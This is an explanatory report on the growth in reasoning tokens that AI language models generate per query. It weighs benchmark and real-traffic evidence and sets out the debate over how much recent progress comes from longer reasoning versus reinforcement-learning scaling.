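# Growth in the number of reasoning tokens that AI models generate per query

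## What are reasoning tokens, and how is their number per query counted?

Reasoning tokens are the text that an AI language model generates to work through a problem before it gives its final answer. Someone who asks a hard mathematics question may see a five-line solution but also pay for several thousand words of hidden working. OpenAI began selling this kind of model with o1 in 2024, and its competitors followed within months. According to OpenAI's current guide for developers, a single response can contain from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

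Forecasters track the number of reasoning tokens per query because each token takes computation. "Per query" can mean per exam question, per call to a model or per finished job, and these counts can move in different directions at the same time.

### Tokens, and why more of them means more computation

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token in English averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word. GovTech Singapore's *Tokens*, a set of teaching notes, splits "She loves ice-cream" into the five tokens "She", "loves", "ice", "-" and "cream". Developers split text differently, so the same paragraph can have different token counts in two models. This alone introduces some error into comparisons of reasoning tokens between companies.

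A model generates text one token at a time. It takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass this calculation through the same number of layers for every question. A model that has to answer immediately therefore gets only that many consecutive steps of calculation, however hard the problem.

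A model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results. Suppose the task is to square 3 and keep squaring the result, retaining only the last two digits each time: 9, 81, 61, 21, 41. Each step needs the result of the one before. A model that writes "61" can read it back on the next pass and continue from there, so it doesn't have to compute the whole sequence in one pass through its layers. Such intermediate text is usually called a chain of thought.

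*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves formal versions of this intuition. A model's depth limits how many serial computations it can perform without intermediate tokens, but T intermediate tokens can raise that number to T. The theorems apply to transformers with constant depth and constant numerical precision, whose internal width grows only with the logarithm of the input length. With T steps of chain of thought, such a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. If it has no steps, or if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input length, it can solve only problems within reach of very shallow circuits (the class AC⁰).

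The same researchers trained small transformers on repeated squaring, composing permutations and evaluating circuits. Without a chain of thought, the models either needed many layers or failed. With one, they succeeded once their depth passed a low threshold.

These theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights. They don't guarantee that training will find that setting, or that every token in a real chain of thought is useful. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) covers designs that instead add sequential steps inside the model, for instance by looping through the same layers several times. Such a model could compute more per answer without generating more tokens, so the token count is a fair proxy for computation only while models reason in text.

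### What changed with o1

Before o1, researchers had been getting models to produce chains of thought since at least 2022, by putting worked examples in the prompt or adding "let's think step by step". For o1, OpenAI added large-scale reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a scoring procedure rewards correct answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that whatever led to a reward becomes more likely. Nobody has to write example reasoning for the model to copy. Training reinforces steps such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach if they lead to more correct answers, even though they make the text longer.

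OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024 and the full version on December 5. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 had learned through training to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and switch approach when stuck. On the 2024 AIME, a US contest for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt each. GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, solved 12%.

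The chains were also much longer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the research group Epoch AI recorded an average output of about 590 tokens per question for GPT-4o, about 3,000 for o1-preview, and about 6,400 for o1 at its high setting. Length and accuracy can also rise together during training, as they did when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning, according to course slides from Stanford (2026).

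OpenAI's announcement included two charts of o1's AIME accuracy. One showed accuracy rising with the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and the other with the computation spent on each answer. Increasing the first is now usually called RL scaling, and increasing the second is called inference scaling ("inference" is the use of a trained model). In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord stresses that the two differ in who pays and when. A developer pays for RL scaling once, during training, and can spread the cost over all later users, while the cost of inference scaling recurs with every query.

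Inference scaling also includes making many attempts at the same problem, which multiplies the tokens used per problem without lengthening any individual chain. When OpenAI had o1 attempt each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 74% to 83%. Picking among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

### Who sets the length, and who gets to see it

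Developers have some control over how long these models reason. OpenAI (2024) introduced an effort setting with the December release. Its levels now range from "none" to "max", but not every model offers all of them. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra, the current flagship, does not support "none". Within a level, the length of the reasoning still varies with the difficulty of the request.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with an explicit budget for reasoning tokens. A sample request in its *Extended thinking* allots 10,000. The company has since moved to effort levels too, which its *Steering thinking* describes as soft guidance with no guaranteed token count. The remaining hard limit caps everything the model generates in one request, including both reasoning and answer. If the cap is too low, the model can reach it before starting the answer, and the customer pays for the reasoning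 but receives no answer. OpenAI suggests that newcomers leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

The number of reasoning tokens depends on default settings as well as deliberate choices. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, warns that reasoning is on by default in Claude Sonnet 5, whereas the same request to Sonnet 4.6 ran without it. An application that switches from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 can therefore start generating reasoning tokens, and being billed for them, with no other change to its requests.

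All this makes comparisons between models unreliable. OpenAI said that o1 used on average 60% fewer reasoning tokens than o1-preview for a given request, but in Epoch AI's records o1 used about twice as many tokens as o1-preview on GPQA Diamond. This is probably partly because Epoch AI ran o1 at high effort there. However, o1 also used more tokens on a mock AIME exam at medium effort, about 10,800 against 8,300, so the effort setting can't fully explain the difference. Both reports may well be accurate, since hard exam questions are not typical requests.

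Many providers hide the raw reasoning and show users a summary instead. OpenAI said in 2024 that it did this because it wanted to be able to monitor an unaltered chain of thought for signs of manipulation, did not want to show users reasoning that it had not trained to follow its policies, and had competitive concerns. Providers still charge for the full hidden text at the price of ordinary output, and they report how many tokens it contained. A sample record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning tokens. Anthropic's equivalent lists 348 output tokens, of which 312 were reasoning tokens.

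The boundary between reasoning and answer is also blurry. Ord points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched off still wrote a visible chain of thought about twice as long as that of the earlier model he takes as its base. The official count of reasoning tokens for this output was zero. Completion tokens, also called output tokens, are therefore usually the safer figure, because they include everything a model generates in response to one request, hidden or not.

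### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

The cleanest measure is the mean number of completion tokens per benchmark question. Epoch AI gives different models the same questions and averages the length of their output, so any change in length comes from the model or its settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 591 tokens per GPQA Diamond question with reasoning off and 13,013 with it on, while its score rose from 66% to 77%. However, few people regularly ask chatbots graduate-level chemistry questions, so these averages may not reflect ordinary use.

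In the same records, the number of tokens needed to reach a fixed score fell while the number used by the best-scoring model rose. On the mock AIME, o1-preview scored 31% in September 2024 using about 8,300 tokens per question. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was released in February 2025 and which Epoch AI does not classify as a reasoning model, also scored 31%, using about 1,600. Over much the same period, the tokens used by the best scorer rose from about 8,000 for o1-mini, which led in September with 47%, to about 13,500 for o3, which led in April 2025 with 84%. The falling number is relevant to the cost of a given level of ability, and the rising one to models at the frontier.

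Models with the same score can use different numbers of tokens. Three models that scored 77% on GPQA Diamond used about 6,400, 7,700 and 13,000. For a fixed score, it makes most sense to take the lowest count among the models available at a given date. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also holds performance constant, but tracks price instead of tokens.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports the mean number of completion tokens per request in real traffic, using logs from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models. Both the questions and the models in these logs change over time. The average mixes casual chat with code, and many requests are single steps by an AI agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly and uses tools such as a file editor between calls. According to Anthropic, the first request after new user input typically contains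 most of the reasoning, and later requests, which only process tool output, may contain none. More agent traffic can therefore lower the average even as total reasoning increases.

Aubakirova and colleagues measure the share of traffic going to reasoning models by counting all the tokens those models process, including the text users send in, rather than only reasoning tokens. If someone sends a 6,000-token document to a reasoning model and gets back a 50-token reply with no reasoning, all 6,050 tokens count toward the share. Epoch AI cautions in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not perfectly clean, since heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months of one another.

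Tokens per finished task are the closest measure of what a customer buys. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. Their agent sent the entire history back to the model in every round, so input tokens far outnumbered output tokens. On average, a task took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a coding puzzle answered in a single round. Two runs of one model on the same problem could differ by a factor of up to 30, although the most expensive run more typically cost twice as much as the cheapest.

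Published token counts per task are not always comparable. *FlowPlan* (2026), which tests a way of making coding agents cheaper, adds up input, output and cached tokens across every call that a method requires, so its totals can't be compared with counts of completion tokens. It also matters whether a count includes failed attempts, because models tend to keep going on tasks they cannot solve. In Bai and colleagues' data, Kimi-K2 used about two million more tokens on the problems that no model solved than on those that every model solved. Leaving out failed attempts would considerably understate its token use.

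Tokens per request can fall while tokens per task rise. Suppose, for example, that two versions of a coding agent fix the same bug. The newer one reasons longer at the start, then works in many small steps and runs the tests after each. Both start with a 2,000-token description of the bug, and with each request they resend everything they have generated so far. The example ignores the text that tools return, to keep the arithmetic simple.

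| Invented figures | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests needed | 4 | 20 |
| Completion tokens in the first request | 3,000 | 4,400 |
| Completion tokens in each later request | 1,000 | 400 |
| Completion tokens per task | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Completion tokens per request | 1,500 | 600 |
| Input tokens per task | 20,000 | 192,000 |

A platform that averages over requests would report a 60% decrease. The customer, who pays by the task, would find that output had doubled and input had grown almost tenfold. A researcher who tested both versions on single exam questions, which resemble the first request more than the later ones, might report an increase of about 50%.

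## How fast has the number grown on benchmarks and in real use?

In spring 2025, Epoch AI published *LLM responses to benchmark questions are getting longer over time*. It found that responses were growing about fivefold a year for reasoning models and 2.2-fold a year for other models, according to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the data-curation company DatologyAI. At the time of Epoch AI's analysis, reasoning models were writing about eight times as many tokens as other models.

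The fivefold rate is based on little data. Epoch AI used three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the mock AIME, and MATH level 5, the hardest tier of a collection of school competition problems. Its records contain only a dozen reasoning models, all from September 2024 to April 2025. The annual rate is therefore extrapolated from seven months of data, over which it equals growth by a factor of about 2.6.

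The rate also depends heavily on the choice of models and questions. The table below shows mean output tokens per question for two of OpenAI's product lines over those seven months. The annual rates are calculated from the two endpoints and are not Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 2,990 | 3,640 | 8,308 |
| o3, high effort (April 2025) | 7,607 | 3,219 | 13,525 |
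| Implied annual change | 4.8x | 0.8x | 2.3x |
| o1-mini, high effort (September 2024) | 1,857 | 1,852 | 8,013 |
| o4-mini, high effort (April 2025) | 7,855 | 3,281 | 14,084 |
| Implied annual change | 11x | 2.6x | 2.6x |

On MATH level 5, o3 produced shorter outputs than o1-preview and scored 98%, up from 82%. Perhaps reasoning gets shorter on questions that models have nearly mastered and keeps getting longer on those they still get wrong. The smaller models fit this pattern less well, since o4-mini produced longer outputs than o1-mini on all three benchmarks, but o1-mini's outputs were unusually short.

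On GPQA Diamond, most of the growth came early. Five reasoning models released by three companies between January and April 2025 each averaged 7,600 to 7,900 tokens per question. Some others used more, up to 13,000 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but o3, which had the best score in April, used 7,600. A fivefold annual trend is hard to see in those months alone.

The trend for other models covers almost two years and looks steadier. GPT-4 averaged 216 tokens per GPQA Diamond question in its June 2023 version, and GPT-4.1 averaged 797 in April 2025, a doubling every year. The rate between the same two models is the same on MATH level 5. Some of the increases were abrupt. When DeepSeek updated its V3 model in March 2025, three months after the original release, the model's average output on the mock AIME rose from about 1,900 tokens to 3,200 and its score from 16% to 38%. Epoch AI classifies o1-mini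 as a reasoning model but not Grok-3, yet Grok-3 generated more tokens per GPQA Diamond question. The 2.2-fold rate therefore partly reflects models that had begun to reason at length without being classified as reasoning models.

Neither rate includes the jump when reasoning models became the top scorers. In June 2024 the best GPQA Diamond score in these records was 54%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which used about 420 tokens per question. Ten months later the best score was 82%, from o3, which used 18 times as many tokens. Most of the increase in tokens came from replacing one kind of model with another, which can only happen once, so extrapolating it would be a mistake.

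### Growth in real traffic

In real use, the numbers are much smaller than on benchmarks and have grown more slowly. Aubakirova and colleagues analysed logs covering more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, with token counts and timings but no text. The mean completion grew from about 150 tokens per request to about 400, and the mean prompt from about 1,500 to over 6,000.

If the starting point is early 2024, as in the caption to the prompt chart, completion length grew by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 1.8 a year. This rate is converted from rounded endpoints and is not a trend that Aubakirova and colleagues fitted. They describe the change as happening "over the past year", which would make the rate about 2.7x, but the longer period seems more likely. Both rates are well below fivefold. Completions were also much shorter than on benchmarks. The average request produced 400 tokens,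 about a nineteenth of what o3 wrote for a GPQA Diamond question.

One reason for the difference is that the OpenRouter average includes every model on the platform. Reasoning models handled a negligible share of the traffic in early 2025 and more than half of it by November. This shift raises the average even if no individual model writes more tokens per request. If ordinary models write 150 tokens per request and reasoning models write eight times as many, as they did on Epoch AI's benchmarks, the average reaches 400 once about 24% of requests go to reasoning models.

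Reasoning models' share of traffic, more than half, is measured in tokens, including prompts, so it can be larger than their share of requests. A quarter of the requests can account for half of the tokens if they are about three times as long as the others. Programming prompts on OpenRouter average three to four times the length of general ones, so the figures are at least compatible. The whole increase in completion length could have come from customers switching to reasoning models. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the increase mostly to reasoning tokens, which is consistent with this explanation, but their published averages don't distinguish longer reasoning from wider use of reasoning.

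Programming's share of tokens also grew, from about 11% in early 2025 to more than 50% by late in the year, according to an automatic classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25% of prompts and responses. Requests to understand, write or debug code often contain over 20,000 input tokens. Much of OpenRouter's other traffic doesn't resemble exam questions. Roleplay, for example, accounted for about half of the tokens that went through open-weight models, and writing the next line of a story probably doesn't require 8,000 tokens of reasoning.

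Agents also hold the average down, because they split a job into many short requests. The share of tokens from requests that ended in a tool call rose through 2025, not counting a spike in May that came largely from one big customer. Tokens per finished job may therefore have grown much faster than tokens per request.

Reasoning tokens are a small part of total tokens, even though more than half of the traffic goes to reasoning models. If the mean request has about 6,000 prompt tokens and 400 completion tokens, then completions, which include both reasoning and answers, make up only about 6% of the total.

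OpenRouter's customers are also not a random sample of AI users. Many are developers, and the platform serves people who want to choose among hundreds of models, although Aubakirova and colleagues call it representative of how people use language models. Traffic in a company's own chatbot app could be quite different.

Total token use has grown far faster than the length of individual responses. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the company's monthly token count at 9.7 trillion in 2024, 480 trillion in 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion in 2026, an increase of about 330 times in two years. On OpenRouter, the average combined length of prompt and completion roughly tripled in about two years. If Google's requests lengthened at the same pace, the number of requests would have to have grown about 100 times to account for the rest of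 the increase.

### Fewer tokens for the same score

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives another example of models using fewer tokens to reach the same score. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort solved roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, using about 43 million output tokens over the whole benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million.

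That is almost a ninefold reduction in eight months, but it comes from a single pair of unevenly matched models. o4-mini was a small model working near the limit of its ability, while GPT-5.2 was a stronger model with its effort turned down. The comparison is still fair, because a customer who wanted 27% on FrontierMath could have switched from one to the other. But it doesn't show how many tokens GPT-5.2 uses when a customer wants its best score. GPT-5.2 also cost more per token, so the saving in money was smaller than the saving in tokens.

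Developers can reduce the number of tokens a model needs by training it to reason more concisely. Epoch AI credits Anthropic with substantially reducing the verbosity of Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Models can also now solve harder problems in a single pass through their layers, without writing out intermediate steps, so a task that once needed a long chain of thought may now need only a short one. Epoch AI does not think reinforcement learning caused this second improvement, and notes that the improvement may require larger models, which use more computation per token.

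Models trained with more computation can need fewer tokens to reach the same score. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines whether limits on training computation still restrain what AI can do if developers can compensate by letting models reason for longer. It was a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models in one band of training computation needed about 1.6 million output tokens for the whole benchmark. Models with about ten times the training computation needed about 111,000, roughly a fourteenth as many.

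Training on concise examples can also reduce token use, at least for small models. DatologyAI trained a model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions about images and compared it with Qwen3.5-4B, a reasoning model of the same size. Over 20 benchmarks, DatologyAI's model averaged about 30 tokens per response and 69.1% accuracy. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 1,284 tokens and 70.4%, so for many questions almost all of its tokens were evidently unnecessary. The long responses did help in one of the eight groups of abilities that DatologyAI tested, and each model got some questions right that the other missed. DatologyAI sells this kind of data curation, so it has an interest in the result, and questions about images may need less step-by-step work than FrontierMath problems do.

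### The token use of the best scorers

Models can need fewer tokens to reach a given score while frontier models use more, because developers can use the saved tokens on harder questions. Ruiloba Portilla's data show both trends. The data come from runs by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, on four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents. When Ruiloba Portilla grouped the runs by the half-year in which each model came out, newer models scored higher at similar token counts.

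For each half-year, Ruiloba Portilla also looked up how many tokens the highest-scoring run had used. This number generally rose on three of the benchmarks, with the long-document test as the main exception. So models could benefit from more tokens before their scores levelled off, although scores still levelled off in every period. The score gain from a tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend.

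In most half-years, the run that used the most tokens did not get the highest score. The largest token count kept rising on AIME 2025 and Humanity's Last Exam but declined slightly on the other two benchmarks.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Each point for the peak score depends on one run, and models with nearly equal scores can differ by a factor of two in token use. The three models that tied at 77% on GPQA Diamond did. A score difference of a fraction of a percentage point can therefore change which token count goes into the trend. Ruiloba Portilla names scarce data as the main limitation, along with a selection of benchmarks that leans towards science and questions with checkable answers.

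### Counts from 2026

Artificial Analysis also adds up the output tokens that each model uses on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. According to its *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 54.3 million tokens at its highest effort setting, about a quarter fewer than the median of 72.6 million for comparable models. Astra scored 57, and the median score was 37.

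With reasoning switched off, the same model used 12 million tokens and scored 45, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)*. Reasoning at the highest setting therefore multiplied its output by about 4.5. If the two growth rates from 2025 had continued, the gap between reasoning models and others would have widened from eightfold in spring 2025 to more than twentyfold by September 2026. This comparison can't refute the trend, because it covers one model on a different set of tests, and the gap between a model's two modes isn't quite the same as the gap between two groups of models. But for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, switching on reasoning had multiplied output on GPQA Diamond by 22. The fivefold rate needs better support than this before anyone uses it for a forecast.

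Astra is also concise on longer jobs. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the two models tied for first place on an index of coding agents, with Astra using the fewest tokens of any agent tested. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* relays that Astra also performed similarly to OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index while using fewer tokens.

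Anthropic's Fable 5.1 appears to generate about twice as many output tokens as Astra on the Intelligence Index, with 110 million according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. The two counts may not be comparable, because that page lists a score of 50 for Fable 5.1, whereas Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a score of 66 at maximum effort when the model came out in September. Artificial Analysis may have changed the index in between, or the page may refer to a different setting.

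Models from different developers also use different numbers of reasoning tokens on identical questions. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), a study of expressions whose meaning depends on context, recorded the mean number of reasoning tokens per trial at each effort level. The highest mean was 7,611 for GPT-5.2, 2,613 for GPT-5-mini and 1,076 for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had helped to write the test material, which may have made the task easier for it. Even so, a sevenfold spread means that a trend line can move considerably because a different company has taken the lead.

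Changing a model's effort setting can alter token use by more than a year of growth at the fivefold rate would. On a benchmark of professional work such as reports and presentations, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 used around eight times as many output tokens at its maximum setting as at its lowest.

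## How much of recent progress comes from longer reasoning?

Reasoning models write much more than their predecessors and score much higher, but developers also changed how they train these models, so longer output may explain only part of the improvement. Toby Ord tried to estimate its share in two essays from October 2025. In the first, he attributes most of the gain from an early reasoning model to longer output. In the second, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he argues that scaling reinforcement learning (RL) will soon become too expensive, so most further gains will require even more reasoning tokens.

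### Splitting the gain from one early model

Ideally, one would compare a reasoning model with the model its developer started from, at the same output length. Ord uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning model and assumes that Anthropic built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI had run 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning off and with several token budgets, which provided a few data points relating its score to its output length.

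On MATH level 5, these points lie close to a straight line if output length is on a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of percentage points:

score = a + b × log₁₀(output tokens)

This line is 6 points above the older model's actual score at the same output length, and Ord credits those 6 points to reinforcement learning. The line rises another 28 points by the time outputs are about 30 times as long. Longer output accounts for 28 of the 34 points gained, or 82%.

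These numbers imply a gain of about 19 points per tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, doubling the length of the output would add about as much as the 6 points from training.

Ord repeated the calculation on two other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
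| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The 92% for the mock AIME is probably too precise. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the true relationship must flatten at both ends, where a straight line can be misleading. Ord reports that if he fits an S-shaped curve instead, longer output still contributes substantially more.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had already used the same data and credited about half of the gain to training and half to extended reasoning. They measured the gain differently, by how much more pre-training the older model would have needed to match the newer model's score. (Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in huge amounts of text.) For the Claude pair, they estimated around 10 times as much, with a range of 1 to 100 times. With its reasoning switched off, 3.7 Sonnet already showed about half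 of this gain on a logarithmic scale, which they attributed to training.

However, 3.7 Sonnet wrote more than 3.5 Sonnet even with reasoning off. Ho and Berg credit the benefit of this extra text to training, while Ord credits it to length. On GPQA Diamond, switching on reasoning accounts for 11 of the 24 points in Ord's total. He credits 9 of the other 13 to training and 4 to the extra text. Crediting all 13 to training would give nearly the even split that Ho and Berg found. Ord's method seems better for this purpose, since users pay for visible working too. The percentages still aren't directly comparable, because Ord counts points and Ho and Berg count equivalent pre-training.

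Anthropic hasn't confirmed that 3.5 Sonnet was the base model for 3.7 Sonnet. Ho and Berg think it's plausible, because Anthropic described 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of 3.5. If Anthropic also improved the base model in other ways, Ord's 6 points include those improvements, so reinforcement learning contributed even less at equal length, which would strengthen his conclusion.

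A bigger problem is that the analysis covers only one pair of models from one company. Ord himself suggests extending it to others. The analysis also uses three benchmarks that test mathematics and science, where reasoning helps a lot. Ho and Berg found that reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models. For example, it barely helped on GeoBench, in which models guess where a photo was taken.

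The 82% is the share of the gain that a user gets only by paying for longer output. Reinforcement learning may still have been necessary for almost the entire improvement. Nobody ran the older model with 30 times as many tokens, but it would probably have gained much less than 28 points, because it hadn't learned to use such long chains of thought. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning is what made the longer output useful.

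### The slopes in the o1 charts

These results come from the first round of reasoning models, where reinforcement learning added perhaps 1% to the cost of training. More reinforcement learning might have made models much better at a fixed output length. To estimate how much better, Ord went back to the two charts of AIME accuracy that OpenAI published with o1.

Both charts show compute on a logarithmic scale covering a range of about 100x. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning (RL) compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL slope is therefore about half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. Going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take four orders of magnitude (10,000x) instead of two (100x). By the same rule, using 10 times as much RL compute raises accuracy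 about as much as using 3 times as many reasoning tokens.

The 10,000x figure is approximate. Calculating directly from the endpoints of 33% and 66% gives about 4,300x. The estimates differ this much because small differences in slope become large when converted into multiples of compute.

Ord checked the rule against later models using a chart from OpenAI's launch of o3. The chart shows accuracy on another version of the AIME over four orders of magnitude of RL compute, three for o1 and one more for o3. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88%, or about 16 points per tenfold increase in compute, almost the same as in the original chart.

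Ord also compared models at equal scores. o3 had about 10 times as much RL training as o1, so o1 should need about 3 times as many tokens to match it, which is consistent with OpenAI's charts. o3 needed about 3 times as many tokens as GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The GPT-5 comparison is weak evidence because Ord doesn't know how much RL compute GPT-5 used. He notes that the result would fit either another tenfold increase or a smaller increase combined with a better base model.

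Jean-Stanislas Denain, who wrote Epoch AI's reply to Ord, finds it hard to draw strong conclusions from slopes read off a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. The missing numbers now matter less, because a version of the o1 charts with relative compute figures confirms the 100x range. But there is still little data, and all the training curves come from OpenAI and measure performance on one kind of mathematics contest.

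Denain's more important objection is that the slope depends on the training method. In a study he cites, a method called ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, another RL algorithm, on comparable benchmarks. The study used much less compute than o1 or o3, so its numbers may not apply at their scale. But OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of training costs. Denain thinks developers have probably made considerable progress since then, largely through better and more varied training tasks.

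### Why Ord expected cheap RL scaling to end

Ord estimates how much reinforcement learning would have to scale to match the improvement from one generation of GPT models to the next, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each generation used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Ord cites estimates by Jones (2021) and Epoch AI that inference has to grow by roughly 1,000x, or three orders of magnitude, to match a 100x increase in training. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so it would have to grow by 1,000,000x.

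Ord calls this an educated guess. He estimates that RL compute had already grown by about 1,000,000x by October 2025, which by the same arithmetic had delivered about one GPT generation's worth of progress. This growth added very little to the cost of training because RL compute started from almost nothing. If it grew from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute between o1 and o3, for instance, total training cost rose by only about 9%.

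That can't continue once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had reached this point. From there, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5, since the total goes from 1 + 1 to 1 + 10. Another 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute isn't feasible. Ord calculates that xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 GPUs in its data center with five data centers of the same size, and use five years of the world's electricity production.

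Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had almost reached this point. He wrote that a further tenfold increase might give them one more jump, but that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". He also thought that pre-training scaling had stalled. The abstract of the preprint version, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025), concludes that most future gains from reinforcement learning will require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens.

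If better methods doubled the RL slope, reinforcement learning would scale as well as inference, and matching the improvement from a GPT generation would take 1,000 times as much RL compute instead of 1,000,000 times. A developer whose RL compute already equals its pre-training compute would still need about 500 times as much training compute in total. Smaller increases would become much more attractive, though. Multiplying that developer's total training compute by 5.5 would improve performance as much as using 10 times as many reasoning tokens, compared with only 3 times as many at Ord's slope. That could easily be worthwhile for a company with heavy traffic.

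Denain accepts much of the rest of Ord's argument. He agrees that adding inference often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning (RL) for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference. Scaling RL can also let models solve tasks that no amount of inference could solve before, but he agrees with Ord that it does so largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs.

He is less convinced that models have stopped getting smarter per token, since the amount of reasoning they can do in a single pass through their layers appears to be growing exponentially. This matters for Ord's conclusion because Ord worries that developers may no longer be able to turn more compute into more intelligence, and may only be able to give models more time.

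Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models do tasks without writing out a chain of thought. It reports results as a time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. Without written reasoning, the horizon took about twice as long to double as the 182 days that an earlier study found for software tasks with written reasoning. The two trends diverge after GPT-4, and Redwood Research concludes that most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning.

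This supports Ord's claim about the main source of progress and Denain's claim that there is another source. At these rates, the horizon grows about fourfold a year with written reasoning and twofold without it. The two studies used different tasks, so we can't conclude that written reasoning accounts for exactly half of the growth.

### Progress since Ord's forecast

Progress hasn't slowed, though one might expect it to have done so by now if cheap RL scaling was ending in October 2025 and pre-training had stalled. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models.

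When Ord published his second essay, the highest score was about 150, from GPT-5 Pro. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. That is a gain of about 24 points in 13 months. If the best score had gone back to rising by 6 points a year, it would have been about 157 by then.

Fable 5.2 is also above the trend for reasoning models, which predicted a score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point. Epoch AI also changed its scoring method shortly before, which moved scores by about one point on average. Progress on this index clearly did not slow down, and it may have accelerated.

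The index may overstate progress on other kinds of work. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in April 2026, it found one on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no external tools, showed none. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

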